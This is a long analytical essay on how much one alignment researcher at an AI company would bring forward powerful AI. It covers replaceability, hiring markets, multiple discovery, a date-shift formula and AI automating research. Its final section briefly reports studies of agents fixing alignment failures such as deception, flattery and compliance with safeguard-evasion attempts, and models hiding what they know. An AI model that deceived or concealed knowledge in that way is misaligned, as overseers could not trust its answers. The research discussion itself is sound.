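| Jobs with transferable skills, such as banking or consultancy | Other workers easily move to another industry | Less than 0.5 |
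| Jobs people strongly want, such as charity work | Few others leave, even if pay falls | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| Highly specialised jobs that employers struggle to fill | The employer still hires everyone else it wants | Close to 1 |

A person's effect can change during a career. Someone who enters a British medical school takes one of a fixed number of places and so adds no doctors. Once qualified, that person enters a more ordinary job market, where O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks one more doctor adds roughly half a post.

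Good measurements are rare even for large professions. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how strongly the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to pay. One put the elasticity at 1.3 to 3.8, and the other at about 0.1. If e_d were 1, these figures would imply between about 0.2 and 0.9 of an extra post. An estimate for alignment researchers, who are far fewer and harder to compare, would be at least as uncertain.

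### When an employer hires everyone good enough

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn argues that many firms have no fixed number of posts and instead hire everyone who meets a standard, which is called threshold hiring. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he said was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. If someone turns down a job at such a firm, nobody replaces them, and the firm has one person fewer. In the formula, e_d is infinite and each new hire adds one whole post.

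Kuhn acknowledged that a firm might do better to spend more on recruitment until it had all the staff it wanted. But technical talent might be so scarce that higher pay wouldn't attract much more of it, and a very profitable firm can afford to be inefficient. In any case, he thought people should base their decisions on what firms actually do.

Christiano replied in the comments that the threshold can move. A trading firm wants to hire anyone who will earn it more than they cost. As more people enter finance, they use up the best opportunities, so an additional trader is worth less and firms gradually raise the threshold. When people leave, firms lower it. Each firm may look as if it has a fixed threshold, even though the industry as a whole follows supply and demand. On this view, a person who turns down Jane Street leaves a gap at first, but the industry later fills part of it by hiring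 somebody it would otherwise have rejected.

Kuhn also thought hiring was too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano didn't see why that should favour assuming that one more applicant means one more worker. He thought people who can't see the details should use the ordinary economic estimate, which Todd, in the same discussion, put at 0.2 to 0.8 of a post for each extra applicant.

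That seems a sensible starting point for the alignment job, though Christiano's argument is weaker there. A trading firm can see from its profits when it has hired too many traders, but an AI company has no comparable measure of what its alignment team is worth, so it may be slow to change its hiring standard. If companies take several years to adjust and powerful AI arrives before they finish, a refusal will reduce alignment staffing by a larger fraction of a post than the long-run formula implies.

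By 2015, 80,000 Hours had stopped giving much weight to the simple replaceability argument. The argument shows that people make less difference than they appear to, but that difference can still be large. If a worker's true impact is half what it appears to be, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The organisation admitted that in its early days it had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, mainly because it feared it had put people off jobs at organisations that do a lot of good, including its own. One of its suggestions was to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The researcher could ask the AI company this, and might learn more from the answer than from any general estimate.

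### The market for alignment researchers

Many people want to do alignment research. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Of these applicants, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If someone turned down an offer, MATS could probably give the place to someone a mentor already wanted, so the refusal would hardly change the number of fellows.

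Research grants can work the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If one of the 60 had withdrawn, the institute could have considered 41 other shortlisted proposals for the money.

Other programmes leave some places empty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about their hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. The programmes with unfilled places seem to accept only applicants who meet a set standard. If one of those applicants declines, the programme may well leave that place empty too, however many people it has rejected.

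The same review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated the technical AI safety workforce at about 620 full-time equivalents. The two counts may cover slightly different kinds of work, but the fellowships are producing far more newcomers than the field could absorb at its 2025 size.

Few advertised AI safety jobs are open to people early in their careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and excludes unadvertised jobs.

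MATS found a likely explanation when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported on the EA Forum that organisations don't have enough senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they look for people who can work almost unaided, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

A shortage of supervisors makes senior researchers harder to replace than junior ones. If an organisation can supervise only four junior researchers and one of them leaves, it can choose a successor from a long list. If the supervisor leaves and the organisation can't find another, it may lose the supervisor's work and be unable to supervise the four juniors. A senior researcher's refusal could therefore reduce the field by more than one researcher. The elasticity formula can't produce that result because it treats all workers as interchangeable.

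The number of applicants is a poor guide to whether an employer will fill a post. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with job-seekers, organisation leaders and recruiters, mentions an opening that attracted 670 applications. It also describes positions that stayed open for months, and organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One experienced applicant went through eight selection stages over eight months. Most of these jobs seem to have been in areas such as operations, policy and communications, so the interviews are weaker evidence about research posts.

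Even if the employer eventually finds someone else, the delay reduces how much work gets done. If the researcher would have stayed for four years and the company takes six months to replace her, it loses an eighth of the time she would have worked. Her replacement might also be worse at the job, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance. If employers can't tell reliably who is best, the runner-up will quite often be just as good.

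A researcher may be easier to replace at an AI company than at a small non-profit. MATS heard that some large organisations had capacity for more people but were held back by internal headcount limits. Under such a limit, a refusal frees a place for the next candidate. MATS also found that the leading companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ to build safety methods into products. If the researcher turns down a job of that kind, her replacement might come from a team that makes models more capable, which would slightly slow that team's work.

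AI companies also show signs of threshold hiring. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's research fellowship since early 2025. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier rounds received full-time offers. That range is what one would expect if Anthropic hires the fellows who do well, though a fixed number of vacancies could also produce it if the rounds differed in size.

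For a junior researcher applying to a large company, a figure near the bottom of Todd's range seems reasonable. The company can probably fill the post, and if it hires somebody from another alignment team, that team can choose a replacement from thousands of recent fellows. For a researcher who can run her own projects and supervise others, the figure is probably close to one and could be higher.

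### Discoveries that others would have made

Losing a researcher matters less if someone else would soon have made the same discoveries. In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that people had independently made similar scientific discoveries in thousands of cases. Some did so almost simultaneously, while others unknowingly repeated work that was several years old. Merton thought this suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist.

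A long list of shared discoveries doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person. The list's length also depends on what counts as the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in 1922, which critics later attacked for being vague on this point, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Merton thought many discoveries with only one discoverer would have had more if rivals hadn't given up when they read the first paper. This is plausible, but it makes his view difficult to test.

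Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes an attempt to count both kinds. Researchers collected the technical terms that evolutionary biologists had used between 1991 and 2006. They then looked for new terms that biologists introduced from 2007 onwards and used again in a later year, and found 3,488. For 197 of these (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is closer to 2–3%, because sometimes the same author wrote both papers.

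Even 5.6% probably understates how replaceable the biologists were. The method misses cases where two people made the same discovery but gave it different names. It also misses anyone who would have made the discovery two years later if it hadn't already been published.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached a conclusion much closer to Merton's by using a broader definition. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that displaced an older one, meaning that later scientists cited the newer paper instead. When several independent papers displaced the same older one, Li and colleagues treated them as versions of one discovery. They concluded that breakthroughs usually have several discoverers. However, two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, so this method may count too many shared discoveries.

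Li and colleagues also found that the number of discoverers has a long tail, meaning that large groups of independent discoverers are more common than Merton's model predicts. Merton had used a Poisson distribution, in which most discoveries have close to the average number of discoverers and very few have many more. Some ideas have many people close to finding them and others have none, so an average rate of replacement may be a poor guide to any particular piece of alignment research.

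In *Idea twins*, Bikard (2020) used software to find recent simultaneous discoveries. The method relies on scientists' tendency to cite two papers side by side when both reported the same finding. Clancy says it produced 10,927 pairs of papers, so simultaneous discovery is clearly not confined to famous historical cases. But Bikard wanted examples for other researchers to study, and a collection of these pairs can't show how likely a given discovery is to have a twin.

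### How long a rival takes

The effect on AI depends on how much later the rival would have succeeded. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber examined. In about 20% of cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in another 18% within two years, but in 34% they were ten years or more apart. The median gap was between two and ten years. Many of these cases came from centuries when there were few scientists and news travelled slowly, so gaps today are probably shorter.

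The delay before someone else does the same work can be very short when several teams are pursuing the same goal. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied such races in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). When biologists work out a protein's structure, they deposit it in a shared database, which can keep it private for up to a year while they prepare their paper. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. In those cases, the world would have had the structure within about a year even without the winning team, and often much sooner.

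Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were only moderately worse off. They were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, and their papers received 20% fewer citations. Scientists therefore have some reason to continue even when they suspect others are ahead, which makes duplicated work more likely.

Hill and Stein selected cases in which a rival had already finished, so these races show how short the gap can be but can't be used to estimate its usual length. Protein structures are also unusually easy to race for, because everyone knows which proteins are important and can recognise a solution. An alignment researcher often has to decide what the problem is before anyone else can compete to solve it.

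### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The best evidence on losing a particular person comes from unexpected deaths, because an early death usually has nothing to do with how the research is going, whereas a scientist may change jobs because the field is declining. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and didn't recover, which suggests that no one replaced what the scientists had contributed to their work.

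Azoulay and Graff Zivin then studied whole fields with Christian Fons-Rosen. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) compared the fields of 452 leading life scientists who had died early with similar fields whose leaders were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published fewer papers in the field, but other scientists published 8.6% more. Within about five years, these outsiders had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

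The amount of research recovered, but its content changed. The newcomers took the field in other directions instead of finishing what the dead scientists had started, perhaps because they had been reluctant to challenge its leader. The friend could cite the recovery as evidence that even the most eminent people are replaceable. But if alignment research follows the same pattern, losing a leading figure could greatly change which methods companies have available, even though it would have little effect on the number of papers after a few years.

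Most researchers aren't stars, so their absence would do less damage to their colleagues' work and make less room for outsiders. Five years is also a long time in AI, since a recovery in 2031 would come too late to affect systems that companies build in 2027.

### How far this carries over to AI

Gaps in AI have ranged from about six months, for the two graduates' copy of GPT-2, to a few years, for chain-of-thought prompting. Rivals took a year to match GPT-4, and the gap for RLHF was perhaps two years. These gaps are generally shorter than Merton's and longer than those in Hill and Stein's races.

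The gaps were shorter when people had a known target. The graduates knew that GPT-2 worked and had OpenAI's description of it, and GPT-4's competitors could see what they had to match. RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting took longer because few people had realised how useful they were. Rivals can usually reproduce a result much faster than they could find it independently, so the shorter gaps don't show how much later someone else would have produced the original.

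Secrecy complicates the comparison with science. A biologist who reads that a rival has solved a problem can move on to another one. AI companies often keep their methods secret, so several may solve the same problem without knowing it. That makes each of their researchers more replaceable, because other companies are already doing the work. Secrecy also means that when only one company has a method, the others may have to wait until they discover it themselves. The growth of the field should shorten these waits, and AI systems that do research could shorten them further.

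The two kinds of replacement combine to reduce the effect of an individual researcher's refusal. Suppose her refusal removes half a researcher from the field on average, and someone else would make her main discovery a year after she would have. The expected delay to the discovery is then about six months. If she is junior and the company can easily fill the post, her refusal might remove only 0.2 of a researcher, and the delay would be about ten weeks. The date shift would be much smaller than either delay.

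If a researcher abstains, the delay before someone else does the work is likely to be shortest for the work she fears most, because several companies may already be looking for any method that would improve their products. But the slow start of RLHF suggests that competition makes a discovery replaceable only once competitors can see its value. A researcher who joins an established team to improve a method that every AI company already uses can expect others to do much the same work if she doesn't. If she has an unusual idea that companies haven't yet noticed, she is much harder to replace, and she can't be sure in advance that the idea won't speed up AI.

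## How far one more researcher moves the date

If the researcher turns down the alignment job, the field may lose between a fifth of a position and a whole one. A short calculation gives a date shift of a few minutes for an ordinary researcher, so most of the uncertainty is about whether she is ordinary.

### The calculation

Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of people whose research brings powerful AI closer. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. In Christiano's square-root illustration, λ is 0.5, so doubling the number of researchers increases the pace by only 41%.

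By taking the job, she adds a fraction r of a post to the field, because some of the people she displaces leave for other work. Only part of what she does there advances capabilities. Call that part s, for spillover, on a scale where the average capabilities researcher scores 1. She then adds r × s to N, which is an increase of r × s / N as a fraction of the whole. A tiny fractional increase in N raises N^λ by λ times that fraction. Over T years, the extra progress is worth about this much time:

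date shift ≈ T × λ × r × s / N

Suppose she stays for five years, λ is 0.5, r is 0.5, s is 0.2 and there are 20,000 researchers. She adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of a capabilities researcher, which is one part in 200,000 of the workforce. With λ at 0.5, that raises the pace by one part in 400,000. Five years is about 2.6 million minutes, so powerful AI arrives about 6.6 minutes sooner.

The 6.6-minute speedup is an average over many possible outcomes. In most of them the researcher doesn't change any release date, but in a few her work is ready just in time for a training run that would otherwise have gone ahead without it.

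Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Low value | Date shift | High value | Date shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years worked (T) | 1 | 1.3 minutes | 10 | 13 minutes |
| Returns to more researchers (λ) | 0.2 | 2.6 minutes | 0.8 | 11 minutes |
| Posts added (r) | 0.2 | 2.6 minutes | 1 | 13 minutes |
| Spillover (s) | 0.05 | 1.6 minutes | 1 | 33 minutes |
| Number of researchers (N) | 100,000 | 1.3 minutes | 5,000 | 26 minutes |

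The inputs are multiplied together, so errors in the same direction compound. If she works for five years, the estimated shift ranges from three seconds, when the other four inputs all take the values that make it smallest, to seven hours, when they all take the values that make it largest.

An exceptional researcher could move the date further. If nobody would replace her and all her work advanced capabilities, so that r and s were both 1, she would move it by 66 minutes at average productivity. To move it by a whole day, she would have to be 22 times as productive as the average capabilities researcher, and to match the 4.4 days in Christiano's case, 96 times. Christiano worked in a much smaller field. If it had 2,000 researchers during his four years, he would have needed to be only 12 times as productive as average, which is believable for someone who guessed that he was among the 100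 most influential.

### Counting researchers and spillover

The 20,000 is a round number chosen for the example, and a good count is hard to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses staff estimates for four leading AI companies from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from operations and product staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list a breakdown of staff by role and seniority among the data they would like AI companies to publish.

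The field's growth is easier to see than its size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. As N grows, each person's share shrinks. If the number of researchers doubled in each of the next two years and then levelled off at 80,000, the date shift in the example would fall from 6.6 minutes to about three.

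N also depends on whose progress decides the date. If one company is well ahead and keeps its methods secret, only its researchers count. With 2,000 of them, the same job would bring powerful AI forward by just over an hour. A job at a company far behind might not change the date at all, unless the company publishes its results or they leak.

Alignment researchers are a small part of any such total. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time technical AI safety workers at about 620, which would be 3% of 20,000. If all of them worked for five years with a spillover of 0.2, and nobody would have replaced them, they would bring powerful AI forward by just under six days. That is not much more than Christiano's guess for his own effect. The difference per person is partly due to the smaller field he worked in, but it also suggests that a few people could account for much of the effect.

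The spillover, s = 0.2, is also an assumption, and the true value varies a lot between projects. It is close to zero for a theorem that no company uses. For early work on RLHF it may have been above 1, which would mean that the work helped capabilities more than the average capabilities project does. The researcher could roughly estimate s for her own job by looking at what happened to the alignment team's last ten projects. If capabilities teams used two of them, and each was worth about as much to those teams as one of their own projects, s is about 0.2.

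### Why λ is below 1

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery and a nearly worthless copy. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

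Some tasks have to wait for others. Trammell imagines engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. AI researchers have the same difficulty. Some computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, and a team often needs the result of one experiment before it can design the next.

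Published values of λ vary widely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study of what happens once AI can do AI research, uses 0.6 but says its authors know of no good evidence for that figure. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates for research and development in general and found an average of about 0.2. The estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the amount of labour, so 0.2 is probably too low for a calculation based on headcount.

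At the other extreme, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives labour an exponent of 0.8, so extra researchers translate "almost fully" into research output. It also supports the idea that better hardware has been the main driver of AI progress. The two findings are compatible because an input with a small exponent can still contribute the most if it grows fast enough.

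Better records of past growth wouldn't be enough to determine λ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that such data identify λ only in combination with other quantities, including how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For example, the same growing workforce could produce the same steady progress in a field where researchers repeat a lot of each other's work but ideas stay fairly easy to find, or in one where they repeat little but each idea takes more work than the last. One more researcher would speed up progress more at first in the second field, where λ is higher.

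An experiment could separate the two effects. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and watching for the point where extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. This would measure λ for AI agents, which may be easier to coordinate than people. For people, 0.5 is a reasonable value to use in the meantime, but it has not been measured.

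### A researcher without extra chips

AI researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas, and hiring another researcher doesn't give a company more chips. The formula should therefore use a smaller exponent than λ. Forethought assumes that labour and the computing used for experiments each account for half of progress in AI software. The exponent for adding researchers without adding chips is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and Forethought's range for it is 0.15 to 0.6. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 lowers the result of the worked example from 6.6 minutes to 3.9.

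Company budgets offer a check on the assumed half. If a company spends well, it will move money between salaries and chips until an extra dollar buys the same progress either way. Cunningham and colleagues show that labour's share of the spending then equals its share of the effect. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a third instead of a half, and λ still 0.6, the exponent is 0.2 and the date shift is 2.6 minutes.

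That calculation assumes that companies can judge what another researcher or another chip is worth to them. It also uses the cost of training models, and research budgets may differ. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. On that evidence, researchers at a leading company may spend much of their time competing for chips.

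How much this matters depends on whether skill can make up for a shortage of chips. A good researcher might design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more computing per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they responded. It is high if chips and researchers can easily replace each other and zero if they are useful only in fixed proportions.

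Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and researchers when they counted computing power directly, which makes the two good substitutes. The elasticity was about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments have come to need more computing power as models have grown. With only 27 observations and a rough guess at how much computing went into research, they couldn't tell which estimate was right. The new researcher can contribute a lot without any more chips if the first is right, but very little if the second is right and chips are already scarce.

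*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the second, more extreme result. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements in training methods that the developers of the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, and estimated how much computing each had taken to develop. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the amount of computing OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight modern chips. So researchers can find many improvements without large experiments, although Barnett didn't weigh the improvements by importance.

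Better algorithms are also only one reason AI improves. Companies train larger models on more chips as well, and would do so without her. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in AI time horizons and more computing accounts for the rest. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes half the time. If computing keeps growing on its own schedule, a gain in algorithms shortens the wait for powerful AI by only 46% as much as it would if algorithms were the only source of progress, so the 3.9 minutes become 1.8.

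The share for algorithms could be lower still. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress in the largest language models to training computing, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made that computing 7.5 times as effective. Because these factors multiply, their contributions should be compared by logarithm, which puts the shared improvements at about a fifth of the combined gain. However, the study left out reasoning models, and it found large differences between companies that came from their own private techniques, which a researcher at an AI company may well be working on.

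*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what would happen if computing grew half as fast. If growth in the number of researchers also halved, time horizons would grow half as fast. If the number of researchers kept growing as before, growth in time horizons would still slow by about 45%. In that model, growth in the number of researchers therefore supplies only about a tenth of the growth in time horizons.

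### Gains that shrink and gains that spread

Like Christiano's few days, her 6.6 minutes will shrink if the field speeds up before powerful AI arrives. If the field is moving three times as fast by then, the 6.6 minutes become 2.2 minutes. Forethought's simulations suggest that such a speedup could easily happen once AI does the research itself. In 57% of them, the field made at least three years of progress, measured at the earlier rate, in a year or less.

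A growing workforce has a similar effect even without AI researchers. When a researcher makes a discovery early, the people who would have found it later have to look for something else, and by then the easy discoveries are gone. In Tadepalli's model, an hour of effective research counts equally towards the goal whenever someone does it. But a larger field does many more such hours of research in a day, so her early contribution saves it less time.

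Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. After three years at that rate, with λ at 0.6, the field would do nearly five times as much effective research a day as it does now. Work that would save an hour today would then save only about 13 minutes. The field can't grow this fast for long, since three years would multiply its staff by 13, but even much slower growth would reduce the effect of early work.

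Investment, by contrast, can increase her effect on the date. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. Suppose her research puts algorithms ten minutes ahead of schedule. If computing stays on its original schedule, powerful AI arrives 4.6 minutes sooner, but if the extra revenue also brings the chips forward by ten minutes, it arrives ten minutes sooner.

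Ordinary reinvestment therefore roughly cancels the reduction for computing. It makes the same things happen slightly earlier, as Karnofsky argued about early product launches, so the effect is still minutes rather than days. A larger effect requires a result that changes how much investors think AI is worth. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so a single impressive product can attract far more investment than it earns in sales. Habryka thinks ChatGPT did this. If every minute of direct progress attracted enough new money to gain another two, the 6.6 minutes would become 20. Very few alignment projects attract that kind of attention, but those few could speed up AI more than all the others combined.

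### Why an average says little about a new idea

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, apart from their spillover. Tadepalli shows how implausible this can be with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That may be true for some kinds of work, but nobody would plan a research programme on that assumption.

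The history of training methods is just as uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations to find out which had made training more efficient. Most of the changes they tested individually improved efficiency less than twofold. Two others accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data.

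If individual contributions were this uneven, two researchers in every hundred would be responsible for 88% of progress. Each of those two would contribute 44 times the average, and each of the other 98 about an eighth of it. In the worked example, one of the two would shift the date by nearly five hours, and any of the others by less than a minute. Nobody would shift it by close to the average of 6.6 minutes. Real contributions are probably less concentrated, since teams usually develop such methods together. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from models far smaller than commercial ones.

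They also found that the two big innovations became more valuable as models grew. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they aimed for better performance. So a new method can look modest when its inventor first tests it and matter much more a few years later, once companies train larger models. This counteracts the tendency of early gains to shrink and makes the effect of a new idea especially hard to judge at the start.

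The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much one person can do on a narrow problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors. Their answers implied that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400. By March 2026 a training run took about 86 seconds, so a 1% speedup saved less than a second.

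For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training methods for large language models become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the whole field takes a little over three days to improve efficiency by 1%. If every speedrun improvement worked equally well in the largest models, one person could match three days of the field's progress in two working days. Most of the improvements clearly don't carry over that well, or companies already have something equivalent. But Muon, a training technique invented for the speedrun, has since become widely used. Averaging all the contributions would obscure its importance.

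For a person opening a new line of research, it makes more sense to divide by the number of people working on that line, n, than by the total number of AI researchers. s/N then becomes w/n, where w is the share of AI progress that comes from the new line. Suppose ten people are developing a method that will supply 1% of AI progress over five years. With λ and r still at 0.5, one more person brings powerful AI forward by 11 hours, a hundred times as much as in the worked example. If nobody would replace her, she brings it forward by 22 hours.

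People usually learn w only afterwards, as they did with RLHF. Suppose the researcher thinks her new line of research has a one-in-fifty chance of supplying that 1% of progress, and will otherwise supply nothing. The expected date shift is then 13 minutes, twice that of the worked example. If early experiments go well and the chance rises to one in two, the expected shift rises to five and a half hours. She will therefore know much more about her likely effect after a year in the job than when she accepts it, and she may still have some say in whether the company publishes the method or builds it into a product.

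## When the replacement is an AI system

By the time the researcher has spent a year in the job and learned how much her work matters, an AI system may be able to do much of it. Her friend assumes the company would replace her with another person. If the company could use AI instead, it might not need to hire anyone, though somebody would still have to decide what the AI should work on.

### What AI can do in AI research

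*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons, which were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026. METR can check the answers to these tasks, but it couldn't do that for much research.

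METR also set some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

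Choosing a good experiment is a different skill from programming one. To separate the two, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had the model under test only describe experiments. A second AI, the same in every run, carried them out on a single chip and reported the results, and the first model then decided what to try next. The model under test had up to 40 hours of chip time for each of eight tasks, which included choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best attempt.

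Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months.

Real research is less tidy than these tasks, where the model could see each attempt's score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for components new to the literature and found none, but the experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people had an advantage. A more important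 limit for the researcher is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose all the problems themselves and didn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving.

### What the companies report

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

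Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to be able to do alignment research too.

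The company's November figures show that the intern's work is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's internal results with an extrapolation that gave AI a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. His ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some tasks that employees assign may be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap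 of more than a hundredfold. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, answers no based on early evidence.

### AI as an alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the measurement closest to the researcher's own job. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Working on one failure at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the model's scores on public safety benchmarks to improve the method.

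The best methods greatly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The researchers had at most eight hours, so this doesn't show what they could have done with more time. But giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents don't need much human guidance on problems like these.

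Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works. They contrast them with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where people may not notice that an AI's answer is wrong. An AI system working on such problems could do harm without anyone realising.

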